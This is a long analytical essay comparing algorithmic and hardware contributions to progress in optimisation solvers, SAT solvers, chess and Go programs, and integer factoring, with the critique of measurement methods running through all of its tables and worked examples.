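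The time limit probably explains most of the difference. Andrea Lodi, who obtained the figure of 68, ran the 1991 and 2007 versions against each other with a limit of 30,000 seconds, a little over eight hours. The 1991 version finished only 15% of the problems and the 2007 version 67%. When a solver runs out of time, researchers usually record the limit as its time. If the new version needs 100 seconds, the recorded speedup cannot exceed 300, however long the old version would have taken. Bixby's yearly doubling comes from multiplying the speedups between successive versions. These versions are closer in ability, so the limit reduces each measured speedup less, and the total is much larger.

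Both numbers are defensible, but each has limits. The figure of 68 is a low estimate, because it counts a run that would take a century as eight hours. No one got the larger figure by solving the same set of problems with both the first version and the last. It also depends most on the problems that were hard at each stage, where speed improved most. On problems that took the 1997 version more than 27 hours, for example, the 2002 version was 528 times as fast on average, compared with 12 times for the whole collection.

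Bixby estimated in 2002 that algorithms for linear programs and the machines running them had each become about a thousand times as fast since the late 1980s. The algorithms became only 2.3 times as fast between 1997 and 2001, which suggests that most of their gain came earlier. On models with more than 500,000 constraints, however, they became over 20 times as fast in those four years.

### The solvers of 2001 and 2020

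Koch and colleagues compared two generations of solvers rather than versions of one product. For each problem, they divided the best time from any leading solver of around 2001 by the best time from any leading solver of 2020. They used the best times because commercial solvers with the same average speed had differed by up to a factor of 1,000 on individual problems, and a user with a particular problem would want the fastest solver for it.

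Both generations of software ran on the same modern computer. To measure the hardware speedup separately, Koch and colleagues ran a version of CPLEX from 2000 on that machine and on an old Pentium III. Over 33 linear programs, the modern machine was 21 times as fast on average, with a range from 16 to 47. In a second test with a different algorithm, it was 20 times as fast, or about half that when they kept it busy with other work.

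| Source of the gain, 2001–2020 | Speedup | Yearly gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 20 | 16% | 4.6 years |
| Linear programming algorithms | 9 | 12% | 6.3 years |
| Mixed-integer programming algorithms | 50 | 22% | 3.5 years |

Better algorithms therefore contributed less than hardware for linear programs, but more than hardware for mixed-integer programs. Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress in linear programming over the period. The gains came from better presolve, more parallel computing and faster arithmetic on matrices that are almost entirely zeros. Mixed-integer solvers benefited from all of this, because they solve linear programs at every node, and also from techniques that reduce the number of nodes, which on one problem fell from 687,056 to 915. The new solvers finished 25 of the study's 339 mixed-integer problems without branching, up from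 2 with the old solvers.

The test favours the new software in two ways. Developers had tuned the new solvers on some of the public problems used in the test. The new solvers could also use up to eight processor cores, while the old ones mostly used one. The hardware estimate comes from old code that cannot use the extra cores, so some of their benefit counts as algorithmic progress.

A much larger omission makes the 50-fold average understate the speedup. The average covers only the 105 mixed-integer problems that both generations could finish within a day. In the newest of the three problem collections, the old solvers could not finish 149 of the 240 problems in a day, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on a typical one of these.

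Faster hardware would not have helped the old solvers much with such problems. Only 14 of the problems took them between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have brought only those under two hours. According to Koch and colleagues, better algorithms typically make a problem solvable first. Algorithms and hardware then both reduce the solving time, and once the problem is easy, only hardware makes much difference. An average over problems that both old and new solvers can solve leaves out the first stage.

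Linear programs rarely go through that first stage. Given enough time and memory, the old solvers could finish almost any linear program that the new ones can. The exceptions are very large. When researchers published a model with 29 million variables in 2008, no solver could handle it. A year later CPLEX solved it in 139 days, and within about ten years newer software on a bigger machine took 16.5 hours.

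### Has the yearly doubling ended?

Some of the slowdown from a doubling every year to one every 3.5 years depends on how researchers score unsolved problems. Koch and colleagues show this by scoring the 240 problems in several ways.

| Time limit | Time recorded for an unfinished problem | Apparent speedup | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | the limit | 37 | 3.8 years |
| 24 hours | the limit | 335 | 2.4 years |
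| 24 hours | 10 times the limit | 1,647 | 1.9 years |
| 24 hours | 100 times the limit | 8,125 | 1.5 years |

The software is the same in every row. Koch and colleagues conclude that one can inflate the speedup almost at will, and they prefer to report the factor of 50 and the share of newly solvable problems separately. This is more honest, but their headline figure and Bixby's therefore measure different things.

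Doubling every year for twenty years would give a speedup of about a million times, far above anything in the table. The average over all 240 problems could be that high only if the old solvers needed roughly 1,400 years for a typical problem they failed to finish. That is conceivable because search time can grow exponentially, and nobody can run the old solvers long enough to check. The 2001–2020 study therefore cannot rule out continued yearly doubling in Bixby's sense.

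There are still good reasons to think progress slowed. Comparisons of CPLEX versions found a 12-fold speedup in the five years to 2002 and a 4.7-fold speedup in the ten years after that. The second figure is somewhat too low, since the 2002 version ran out of time on a quarter of the problems, but the gap between the two rates is wide. Koch and colleagues also report that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems than the last. Their own comparison starts around 2001, after much of the rapid improvement of the late 1990s.

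Their factor of 50 can't be compared directly with the 4.7, because the two studies used different problems and Koch and colleagues took the fastest of several solvers. Dividing one by the other therefore doesn't show a tenfold gain after 2012, or that progress accelerated.

### SAT solvers and the time-leap experiment

In a SAT problem, each true-or-false variable might stand for whether a particular guest comes to a dinner. Suppose there are four rules. If Ann comes, Bob must come. If Ann comes, Cara must come. Bob and Cara cannot both come. Ann or Dan must come. A solver might start by setting Ann's variable to true. The first two rules then require both Bob and Cara to come, which breaks the third, so Ann cannot come and Dan must.

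Until the late 1990s, the leading complete solvers used the DPLL method, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland. It guesses a value, works out the consequences and goes back to change a guess when it reaches a contradiction. If the solver had already made guesses about twenty unrelated guests, it might change one of those and then try Ann again, failing for the same reason. In the worst case, it could repeat this failure about a million times, once for every combination of the twenty guesses.

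Conflict-driven clause learning removes the repetition. After a contradiction, the solver traces which guesses caused it and adds a rule that forbids them, in this case "Ann does not come". It can also skip back past guesses that had nothing to do with the contradiction. Clause learning, data structures that speed up following consequences, and better ways of choosing the next variable together produced such large gains that researchers speak of a revolution.

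Fichte and colleagues set up their time-leap experiment as a contest between two teams. Team Software used three solvers dating from 2016 to 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Team Hardware used three solvers dating from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. The table shows how many of the 200 problems each solver finished, including in runs that paired software and computers of similar age.

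| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| Siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average of old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average of new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

Team Software solved 94 problems on average, and Team Hardware solved 80. If a problem counts as solved when any member of a team solves it, both teams solved 124. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, and the result is too close to support a much stronger claim.

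Running the old software on the new computer raised the average number of problems solved by 27, and running new software on the old computer raised it by 41. Doing both raised it by 138, which is more than the sum of the separate gains. This is partly because of the 15-minute limit, since a problem that needs both improvements to finish in time doesn't count towards either separate gain. The benefit of hardware also depends heavily on the program. Siege solved 56 more problems on the new computer, while Grasp solved only 3 more.

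The choice of starting date matters even more than the choice of scoring. All three old solvers already learned from conflicts, so the comparison measures only the progress made after that technique was introduced. Fichte and colleagues also tried older DPLL programs but left them out because the best of them solved fewer than 20 problems, even on a modern machine.

In a side test, Fichte and colleagues ran two solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without special tricks for particular machines. On the 2019 computer, his DPLL solver finished 4 problems and his clause-learning solver finished 98. When they simplified the problems with a preprocessor before running the solvers, the DPLL solver finished 45, but the clause-learning solver finished only 104. Preprocessing and clause learning partly do the same work, so their separate gains do not simply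 multiply. Koch and colleagues give such overlap as one reason for not dividing the progress of mixed-integer solvers among individual techniques.

The experiment also cannot measure gains on problems that need more than 512 megabytes of memory. Many recent competition problems are too large for the old computer, so Fichte and colleagues chose a collection from earlier competitions and limited every program to that amount of memory.

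### Competitions and retrospective surveys

SAT solvers compete every year or two, and the organisers publish the running times. Grace used the results from 2007, 2009 and 2011 to measure progress on problems that nobody had chosen for their speedups. She found 189 cases in which an industrial or handcrafted problem appeared in two consecutive competitions and some solver finished it, and she compared the best time in each competition. The organisers used the same type of machine in 2007 and 2009 and a newer one in 2011.

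In her summary, Grace puts the improvement at 5–15% a year, which would mean a doubling every 5 to 14 years. Her detailed results are somewhat higher. The 189 problems took 35% less time on average after two years, a speed increase of about 24% a year. For randomly generated problems, the rates are about 13% for the easier ones and 40% for the harder ones. Progress was much faster in the second interval than in the first, and the new machines probably account for only part of the difference.

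Even these rates are low partly because of how Grace averages. She sets every old time to one and takes the mean of the new times. If one problem takes as long as before and another takes a hundredth of the time, the mean new time is 0.505, a speedup of about two. The geometric mean, which most studies of optimisation solvers use, would give a speedup of ten. Her method suits someone who spent equal time on every problem with the old software and wants to know how much sooner the whole batch will finish. A huge gain on one problem adds little to her average speedup, so her rates are not directly comparable with those of Koch and colleagues.

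Retrospective surveys show much faster progress. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, compared solvers from 1994 to 2008 on nine problems, and Grace reproduces the times. On one problem, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds and Grasp, from 1996, took 0.02 seconds. That is a speedup of about 15,000 times in two years, although it is unclear whether both solvers ran on the same hardware. Grasp was an early clause-learning solver, so the jump coincides with the new technique.

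The same table also shows little progress between 2003 and 2008. Solvers from both years could solve seven of the nine problems, but the later one was slower on four of them and less than three times as fast on the rest. The measured yearly rate of improvement therefore depends heavily on the starting year, from very high if a survey starts in 1994 to almost zero if it starts in 2003. Grace notes that Marques-Silva had selected an earlier, partly overlapping set of problems to illustrate fast progress, and she distrusts this kind of selection.

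The competitions also offer some evidence on where recent gains come from. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University, includes an analysis of how much each solver adds to the performance of the whole field. New techniques and more efficient implementations contributed about equally. The two solvers that contributed most lost their competitions to versions of an established program, Maple. Small refinements to a good solver were as likely to produce a winner as more substantial changes, as one would expect once the gains from clause learning had spread through the field.

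### Solvers for new hardware

*An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, a 2026 review, lists several new solvers from Chinese companies, including COPT (2019), Alibaba's MindOpt (2020) and Huawei's OptVerse (2021). Some of them already rank among the top performers in public benchmarks for linear and mixed-integer programs. This suggests that a new team can reproduce much of several decades of progress in a few years, but the rankings do not measure how fast the best solvers are improving.

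Some recent work is meant to make solvers more reliable rather than faster. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025) presents the first open-source delta debugger for mixed-integer solvers, a tool that shrinks a problem on which a solver fails until the cause is easier to find. Greater reliability makes a solver more useful, but comparisons of running times do not measure it.

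Changes in hardware have made further speedups harder. Faster single processors used to help every version of the software. Newer chips have extra cores, which a mixed-integer solver uses mainly to examine more nodes at once. Better algorithms reduce the number of nodes, which leaves less for the extra cores to do, so Koch and colleagues describe progress in hardware and progress in algorithms as partly at odds.

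Graphics processors contain thousands of small cores and work best when all of them do the same arithmetic on large tables with few zeros. Simplex and interior-point methods are poorly suited to this hardware because they work on tables that are nearly all zeros, and many of their steps must wait for earlier ones. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors.

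Researchers have since developed linear programming methods that suit these chips better. At each step, such a method multiplies the table of constraints by a list of numbers and makes a small correction to the current plan, whereas an interior-point method solves a large system of equations. The cores can share the multiplication, but the method may need a great many steps to reach a precise answer. Its speedup over an interior-point method therefore depends on how much error the user accepts.

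The result also depends on the machine. A method of this kind can be slower than simplex on a single ordinary processor but faster on a graphics processor. In a time-leap experiment, the new software would then perform poorly on the old computer, and the old software would gain little from the new computer, so most of the improvement would appear only when the new software ran on the new computer.

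## Chess and Go programs: turning playing strength into computing power

A chess program gets a certain amount of time for each move and plays as well as it can, so a better program wins more games rather than finishing sooner, as a better solver would. Researchers therefore measure progress in Elo points. To convert those points into an algorithmic speedup, they must first find out how many points a program gains when its computing power doubles.

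If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth a half, is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, and a lead of 200 points gives 76%.

Most chess programs look ahead through the possible moves and replies, and score the positions they reach with a formula called an evaluation function. The number of positions grows quickly as a program looks further ahead. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a game with ten possible moves at each turn, where looking four moves ahead means 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means a million. Real programs skip many unpromising moves, and Grace cites an estimate that a chess program needs about six times the speed to look one move further. In the 1970s, Ken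 Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that each extra move of lookahead added about 200 rating points, or 77 points per doubling of speed, though the gains shrank above a rating of 2,000.

### Converting points into a speedup

If every doubling of computing power adds k points, a program that is D points stronger than another on the same machine has a speedup of

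S = 2^(D/k)

Suppose a new program is 200 points stronger than an old one. If k is 100, the old program needs two doublings of computing power to catch up, so the speedup is 4. If k is 50, it needs four doublings, and the speedup is 16. Halving k squares the speedup, so a modest error in k can make the estimate badly wrong.

A single program can have very different values of k at different speeds. Hippke (2021), in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, measured this for Stockfish 8, a leading open-source program from 2016. Hippke started from Stockfish's rating on a known machine, played it against a copy with half the thinking time, and repeated the halving twelve times. The table averages the results over three doublings at a time and also gives the speedup equivalent to a 200-point improvement.

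| Positions examined per move | Rating | Points per doubling | Speedup equal to 200 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 | 1.7 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 | 3.8 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 | 7 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 | 800 |

The bottom row is the least reliable. Hippke began with only 100 games per step, too few to measure the final 14-point gain with any precision. The number of positions per move at which the decline starts also differs between programs. Stockfish 8 fell below 70 points per doubling at around a million positions per move, but Houdini 3, an older program, didn't until beyond four million. Even so, a researcher who applies the forum figure of 60 points per doubling to every program and machine will badly misjudge some speedups.

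### What the historical record shows

Grace credits hardware with roughly half of the 50 or so points a year that chess programs gained. The yearly gain is better supported than hardware's share of it. On the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, the best program improved by about 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007, and a 1994 estimate put the gain since 1960 at about 40 points a year. If software supplied 25 points a year, and doubling computing power adds 60 points, then software improvements had the same effect as doubling computing power every 2.4 years, or increasing it by 33% a year.

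The ratings rose quite steadily. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found only one notable jump on the Swedish list between 1984 and 2018, worth about four years of ordinary progress. It came in 2008, when the list moved to faster computers and a new version of Rybka, a very strong program, took the lead. According to Grace, the average program gained 120 points at the time, so crediting the whole jump to Rybka would overstate the progress in software.

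Go players measure a difference in strength by the number of extra stones the weaker player needs at the start to make the game even. Grace estimates that Go programs improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Her evidence includes the Ing challenges, held until 2000, in which the best programs played strong young players. The smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but did not fall over another three years. A later program, Zen, gained close to one rank a year on a public server.

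In experiments Grace reports, doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, with smaller gains at higher speeds. If a stone is worth about 100 points and computers double in speed every two years, faster hardware adds half a stone a year. That fits her estimate that hardware accounts for around half of the progress in Go as well.

Thompson and colleagues attribute far more of the improvement in chess to hardware. They gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990, as part of a study that also covers weather forecasting and protein folding. They fitted a straight line relating the programs' ratings to the logarithm of their computing power.

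| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Points per doubling | 73 | 74 |
| Variation in ratings that computing power explains | 88% | 49% |

Chess programs used 38% more computing power each year on average, an increase of 0.14 orders of magnitude. At 242 points per order of magnitude, this corresponds to 34 points a year, or 90% of their actual improvement of 37.6 points a year. Thompson and colleagues suggest that better algorithms might explain part of the remaining variation.

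Thompson and colleagues measure computing power in chess by the number of positions a program examines per second, which depends on the code as well as the machine. A program appears to have more computing power if a programmer finds a quicker way to list the legal moves, and less if its evaluation function is made slower and more careful. They also acknowledge that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it. For Go they use floating-point operations per second, which is closer to a pure measure of hardware.

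### When hardware and software improve together

Suppose a doubling of computing power adds 60 points to the best rating, computers double in speed every two years, and better software adds another 20 points a year. The best rating then rises by 100 points every two years. A straight line relating ratings to doublings of computing power fits perfectly, with a slope of 100 points per doubling. That slope attributes the whole gain to hardware, even though software supplied two fifths of it.

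A regression of this kind can therefore explain nearly all the variation in ratings and still get the cause of the progress wrong. Grace describes an earlier example in which Levy and Newborn, two writers on computer chess, tried to confirm that an extra move of lookahead is worth 200 points by comparing the hardware and ratings of 1978 and 1989. Their figures matched only if software had barely improved in those eleven years, which Grace finds implausible.

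Grace avoids this mistake by taking k from experiments and rating-list comparisons rather than from the overall trend, but the result still depends on k. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, expected about 200 points from a tenfold increase in speed. With that figure, hardware's share of the progress in Thompson and colleagues' chess data falls from 90% to about 75%.

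Adding the year to the regression as a second explanatory variable, to stand for software, is of limited help because the year and computing power are closely correlated. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), which also uses Stockfish to study the returns to research effort, gives a rule of thumb for this problem. If two explanatory variables have a correlation of ρ, then n observations separate their effects only as well as n(1 − ρ²) observations would if the variables were uncorrelated. In the chess data, the year alone explains 88% of the variation in the logarithm of computing power, so the 31 programs in the regression are equivalent to about four with uncorrelated variables. The 104 Go programs are equivalent to about 27.

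Thompson and colleagues checked their result by comparing changes in computing power from one program to the next with changes in rating. This removes the upward trend the two share. In Go, the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell slightly, from 246 rating points to 209. In chess, it fell from 242 to 93, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation.

The drop in chess does not prove that hardware mattered little. The predicted changes were typically wrong by almost 1,800 points, about half the rating of the best program in the data, so the figure of 93 is very uncertain. Thompson and colleagues also point out that the test works only if faster hardware helps immediately, but programmers may need time to take advantage of it.

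They base their causal claim on experiments rather than the regression, since engineers in these fields routinely test whether more computing power improves results. Such tests establish that faster machines play better chess, but measuring how much software improved over the same years requires running the old programs again.

### Old and new programs on the same machines

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment of this kind. He proposed two matches to separate three sources of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

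In one comparison, the old program runs on a computer of its own time, and the experimenter slows the new program until the two are equally strong. The slowdown measures how much better programmers have become at the task the old program was designed for. In the other comparison, the new program runs on a modern computer, and the experimenter speeds up the old program until it plays equally well. This speedup also includes the gains from adapting the new program to modern machines.

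Christiano gave a hypothetical example in which the new program needs 1% of the old computer's power to match the old program, while the old program would need 10,000 times the modern computer's power to match the new one. The speedup is 100-fold on the old hardware and 10,000-fold on the modern hardware, and adaptation to hardware accounts for the difference. He cautioned that the match on old hardware understates software progress to the extent that programmers have stopped working on slow machines.

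*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) first compares Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing power to play equally well. A good home processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. The speedup from software therefore doubled every 1.6 years, and the speedup from hardware every 2.7 years. When Hippke slowed the new version to match the old one, the factor was about 27. That result rests on only ten games, but it gives little sign of adaptation over those eight years at the speeds tested.

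The hardware share of the rating gain depends on the opponents. Running Stockfish 3 on eight times the hardware added 189 points. This is half the 379-point gap between the two versions on a rating list that includes many programs, but only 30% of the 631-point gap that the Stockfish team found by playing its own versions against each other. Hippke's table for Stockfish 8 also comes from a program playing itself, so it probably overstates the points per doubling.

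The second comparison covers about 25 years. Rebel 6, a strong program in the mid-1990s, was rated 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium computer. Hippke first ran 1,000 games between Rebel and Stockfish on a modern machine. Stockfish won them all, which showed that it was stronger but not by how much. In a longer test of 1,911 games on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and won none, which implies a rating gap of 941 ± 63 points.

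Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,630 at that speed, which puts Rebel at 2,689 on the modern machine. So about 200 times the computing power added only 274 points to Rebel's original rating. Hippke attributes 23% of the total gain of 1,215 points to hardware and 77% to software.

This split comes from upgrading the computer first and the program second. The opposite order gives software a much smaller share, because the newer software makes better use of extra computing power. Hippke estimates that Stockfish 8 would have played at about Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,860, on a 1997 home computer. Programs of the time did not reach that level on home computers until around 2006. The estimated rating is about 450 points above Rebel's original one, which is well under half of the total gain. The comparison is rough because the ratings come from different lists, the 1997 computer was faster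 than Rebel's, and Stockfish 8 is weaker than Stockfish 13.

The speedup depends even more on whether the test reduces the newer program's computing power or increases the older one's. Stockfish 13 matched Rebel when it examined 20,000 positions per move and Rebel examined 16 million. That is a factor of 800, or about 31% a year over 25 years, although a position can take more work to evaluate in one program than in the other. Modern hardware had given Rebel about 36 points per doubling of computing power. At that rate, Rebel would need another 26 doublings, or some 70 million times the computing power, to make up the remaining 941 points. That is roughly one doubling a year, and Rebel would need still more computing power if its gains continued to shrink.

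In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) give the same reason why estimates for image recognition depend so much on the chosen score. Early methods can reach an easy score with more computing power, but they might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one.

Erdil and Besiroglu also report a 2022 analysis by Adamczewski, who compared chess programs at a fixed clock speed and found hardware about twice as important as software. That is nearly the reverse of Hippke's result for Rebel. The two results could differ because they cover different years, compare different strengths of play, or measure hardware differently. Newer processors can do more work in each clock cycle, so holding clock speed fixed may credit some hardware progress to software.

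### Neural networks in the evaluation function

For years, Stockfish scored positions with a formula that its programmers wrote and adjusted. Since version 12, released in 2020, it has by default used a neural network, a function whose many numbers a computer adjusts to fit examples. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the developers redesigned the network for version 14 in 2021 and built a training program that runs on graphics processors. The team behind Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, supplied billions of positions for the training. In 2023, the developers removed the older formula in version 16.

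The tests above count only the computing power a program uses during a game, not during earlier training. Hippke's factors of 32 and 800, both involving Stockfish 13, therefore include the benefits of training but not the computing power it required. Christiano wanted to leave out anything a program had learned with more computing power than the old program's developers could have used, or at least to measure its effect. He planned to use a version of Stockfish from before it had a neural network.

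The same difficulty arises, on a smaller scale, with tables of solved endgames. According to Hippke, the tables for positions with up to seven pieces take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 points to playing strength. Even the hand-written formula depended partly on hardware, because Stockfish's developers test changes to the code by playing thousands of fast games. When they released version 9, before the switch to neural networks, they thanked the people who donate processor time.

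In Go, neural networks made a larger difference. A commenter on Christiano's post says that KataGo, an open-source program, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search, while older programs could not reach that rank even on large groups of computers. The commenter attributes the improvement mainly to hardware that made neural networks practical, since the search methods were already fairly old. In the 2025 forum thread *The future of computer chess*, Blass quotes another participant who asks whether graphics processors should count as a jump in software or in hardware, and doubts that neural networks would have mattered nearly as much without them.

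Whether to count the computing power used to train a neural network depends on the purpose of the comparison. It hardly matters to someone choosing a program to run on a given computer, because millions of users can share one trained network, so for them the network is an algorithmic speedup like any other. But a measure of what programmers achieved without more hardware has to count training as an input.

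A comparison between chess and machine learning needs a stricter rule, because a neural evaluation function is progress in both fields. Including it in the chess record makes chess look more like machine learning simply because chess programs now use machine learning. An independent chess record should stop before Stockfish adopted its neural network in 2020, and a Go record should stop before AlphaGo, the neural-network program that beat a professional player in 2015. The Go data of Thompson and colleagues continue past that point, so their estimate for Go already combines the two fields.

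## Factoring and scientific simulation: where hardware and algorithms are hard to separate

Hippke could test a 1990s chess program on a modern machine because it still runs. In factoring and scientific simulation, the evidence comes mostly from very large, one-off computations. Each used the newest method on the newest machines, often with a larger budget than the one before, and hardly anyone has repeated one with an old method.

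### Factoring records

Factoring a whole number means finding the primes that multiply to give it, such as 3 and 5 for 15. The RSA encryption system, invented in 1977, relies on the belief that nobody can do this for the product of two very large primes. In 1991 the company behind RSA published a list of such products as a challenge. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), researchers use the records for factoring these numbers to decide how long encryption keys must be.

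The early entries in the table come from the University of Washington's *A bit of factoring history*. A core-year is one processor core working for a year, and a GPU-year is the same for a graphics processor. (Some RSA numbers take their names from their digits and others from their binary digits, or bits, so RSA-768 is smaller than RSA-250.)

| Year | Number | Digits | Computation | Digits gained per year |
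|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | | 41 | | |
| 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | 5,000 MIPS-years | 3.8 |
| 2010 | RSA-768 | 232 | | 6.4 |
| 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | 2,700 core-years | 1.8 |
| 2026 | RSA-896 | 270 | 30 GPU-years | 3.3 |

Grace puts growth in the factoring record at about 5.5 digits a year. In her summary she applies this rate to the two decades before 2013, but in her detailed account she applies it to the whole period since the 1970s, when the record was around 20 digits. She gives 222 digits as the latest record, although Scientific American's *Record 232-digit number from cryptography challenge factored* had already reported a longer one. These slips hardly change the rate, but growth has slowed considerably since 2010, to an average of about 2.4 digits a year.

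Digits per year is a poor measure of algorithmic progress, because the challenge never limited how much computing a team could use. Grace found that the amount of computation behind the records, measured in standardised units of processor time, grew about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. At the long-run SPECInt rate of 26% a year, one processor would have become about a hundred times as fast in twenty years. The other factor of a hundred would have come from using more processors for longer. Factoring RSA-129 took 1,600 computers eight months, and factoring RSA-250 took tens of thousands of machines a few months.

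### The quadratic sieve and the number field sieve

The team that factored RSA-129 used the quadratic sieve, and every later record in the table was set with the number field sieve. Both methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number being factored, N.

For N = 1649, dividing 41² by N leaves a remainder of 32, and dividing 43² by N leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². Dividing 41 × 43 by N leaves 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder when divided by N. The difference between 114 and 80 is 34, which shares the factor 17 with N, so N = 17 × 97.

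For a large N, the program collects millions or billions of remainders that have only small prime factors, as 32 and 200 do. It then uses linear algebra to find a combination whose product is a square. The collecting step, called sieving, takes most of the work. In the quadratic sieve, the remainders have about half as many digits as N. The number field sieve uses a more elaborate number system in which the numbers it tests are much smaller, and so more likely to have only small prime factors.

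The usual estimates of the number of operations are

quadratic sieve: exp(√(ln N × ln ln N))

number field sieve: exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

where exp(x) is e to the power x, and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. The cube root in the second formula makes its exponent grow more slowly as N gets longer.

| Digits in N | Quadratic sieve | Number field sieve | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
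| 100 | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | quadratic sieve, 2.9 times |
| 124 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | about level |
| 250 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 6.9 × 10²³ | number field sieve, 270 times |

These figures leave out a correction that multiplies each exponent by a number close to 1. The correction disappears as N approaches infinity, but it is too large to ignore at 250 digits. The two exponents there are about 60 and 55, so changing either by 10% changes the ratio by a factor of at least 240. The estimate of 270 could therefore be hundreds of times too high or too low.

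The formulas are more reliable for comparing similar sizes with the same method, because most of the correction cancels. Factoring RSA-240 took about 1,000 core-years in 2019. The formula predicts that RSA-250 should take 2.65 times as much work, and the same team needed about 2.7 times as much on the same type of processor.

For numbers of around 100 digits, the better method depends on the program. Stamm-Wilbrandt factored RSA-100 on a six-core desktop computer. The program msieve, which normally uses the quadratic sieve at this size, took 93 minutes on a single thread. CADO-NFS, a free program for the number field sieve, took under 8 minutes on all six cores, or less than 48 core-minutes. The number field sieve thus needed about half the processor time, at a size where the formulas favour the quadratic sieve. But Heinrichs and Januszewski, in *cuda-mpqs*, report state-of-the-art speed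 at around 100 digits with a quadratic sieve that runs entirely on graphics processors. In July 2026 they used it to factor the 155-digit RSA-155.

### How much of the gain came from algorithms?

According to the University of Washington's history, the method used for RSA-129 would take an estimated 100 million times as long on a 250-digit number. The running-time formula alone gives about 260 million. Comparing the predicted increase with the work RSA-250 actually required gives a rough measure of algorithmic progress between 1994 and 2020.

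The difficulty is converting between units. A MIPS-year is a year's work for a machine that performs a million instructions per second, by convention the VAX 11/780. Grace converts a year on a 1 GHz processor to 1,000 MIPS-years and thinks the true value is a little higher. By that rule, RSA-250 took about 1,100 times as much computation as RSA-129. Henning estimates that a 2021 core is nearly 18,000 times as fast as the VAX, which would raise the ratio to about 9,600. That ratio is probably too high because the RSA-250 team used slower cores.

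Either way, the increase was far below 100 million-fold. The implied algorithmic speedup at 250 digits is between 10,000-fold and 90,000-fold, or 43–55% a year over 26 years. This includes code improvements as well as the change of method, and it depends on an untested extrapolation. It also applies only to a size that nobody would have attempted in 1994. At 129 digits, the number field sieve's advantage is only a factor of about 1.2, according to the formulas.

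Factoring algorithms continued to improve after the number field sieve became standard. *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* reports that better algorithms let the team factor RSA-240 with much less computing than earlier records or Moore's law had suggested, but it does not say how much less.

The 2026 records are harder to classify. Eric Lu of the software company Cognition factored RSA-260 in September. Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* reports that he used the existing number field sieve and an optimised version of CADO-NFS. He moved the heaviest stages to graphics processors with the help of AI coding agents. The computation took 4,900 GPU-days, including 3,813 for sieving, and Lu put the equivalent cost at about $414,000. He estimates that his sieving was about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known practice.

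This tenfold gain came from running the same mathematical method on new chips, which were of little use until someone rewrote the program for them. The rewrite makes it more than a hardware gain, though not an algorithmic speedup in the sense of a better mathematical method.

The same applies to RSA-896, the largest of these challenge numbers to be factored publicly. Stephen Weis of Anthropic announced the result later in September, after a ten-day run that used up to 2,048 graphics processors. According to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?*, Weis said the experiment did not significantly speed up the algorithm itself.

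Current practice requires keys of at least 2,048 bits. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, estimates that breaking one would take about ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. Rumours spread in late November 2026 that an AI laboratory had broken one, but Rzeczpospolita found no public evidence of this.

### Better guarantees and easier versions of the problem

Both sieve formulas rely on unproven assumptions. The best proven guarantee for any method, from 1992, has the same form as the quadratic sieve's formula. In November 2026 Google published a paper, attributed to its AI system Cogentic, that claims a better guarantee. According to Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026), the new guarantee has the form of the number field sieve's formula, but with 105 in place of 1.923. Other mathematicians still have to check the proof.

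If the proof is right, it advances theory but has no practical effect on speed. If we ignore the smaller terms, the new bound is lower than the old one only for numbers with more than about 18 trillion digits. A survey that counts improvements in proven growth rates would record a large gain in 2026, even though a survey of the sieves people use would record none.

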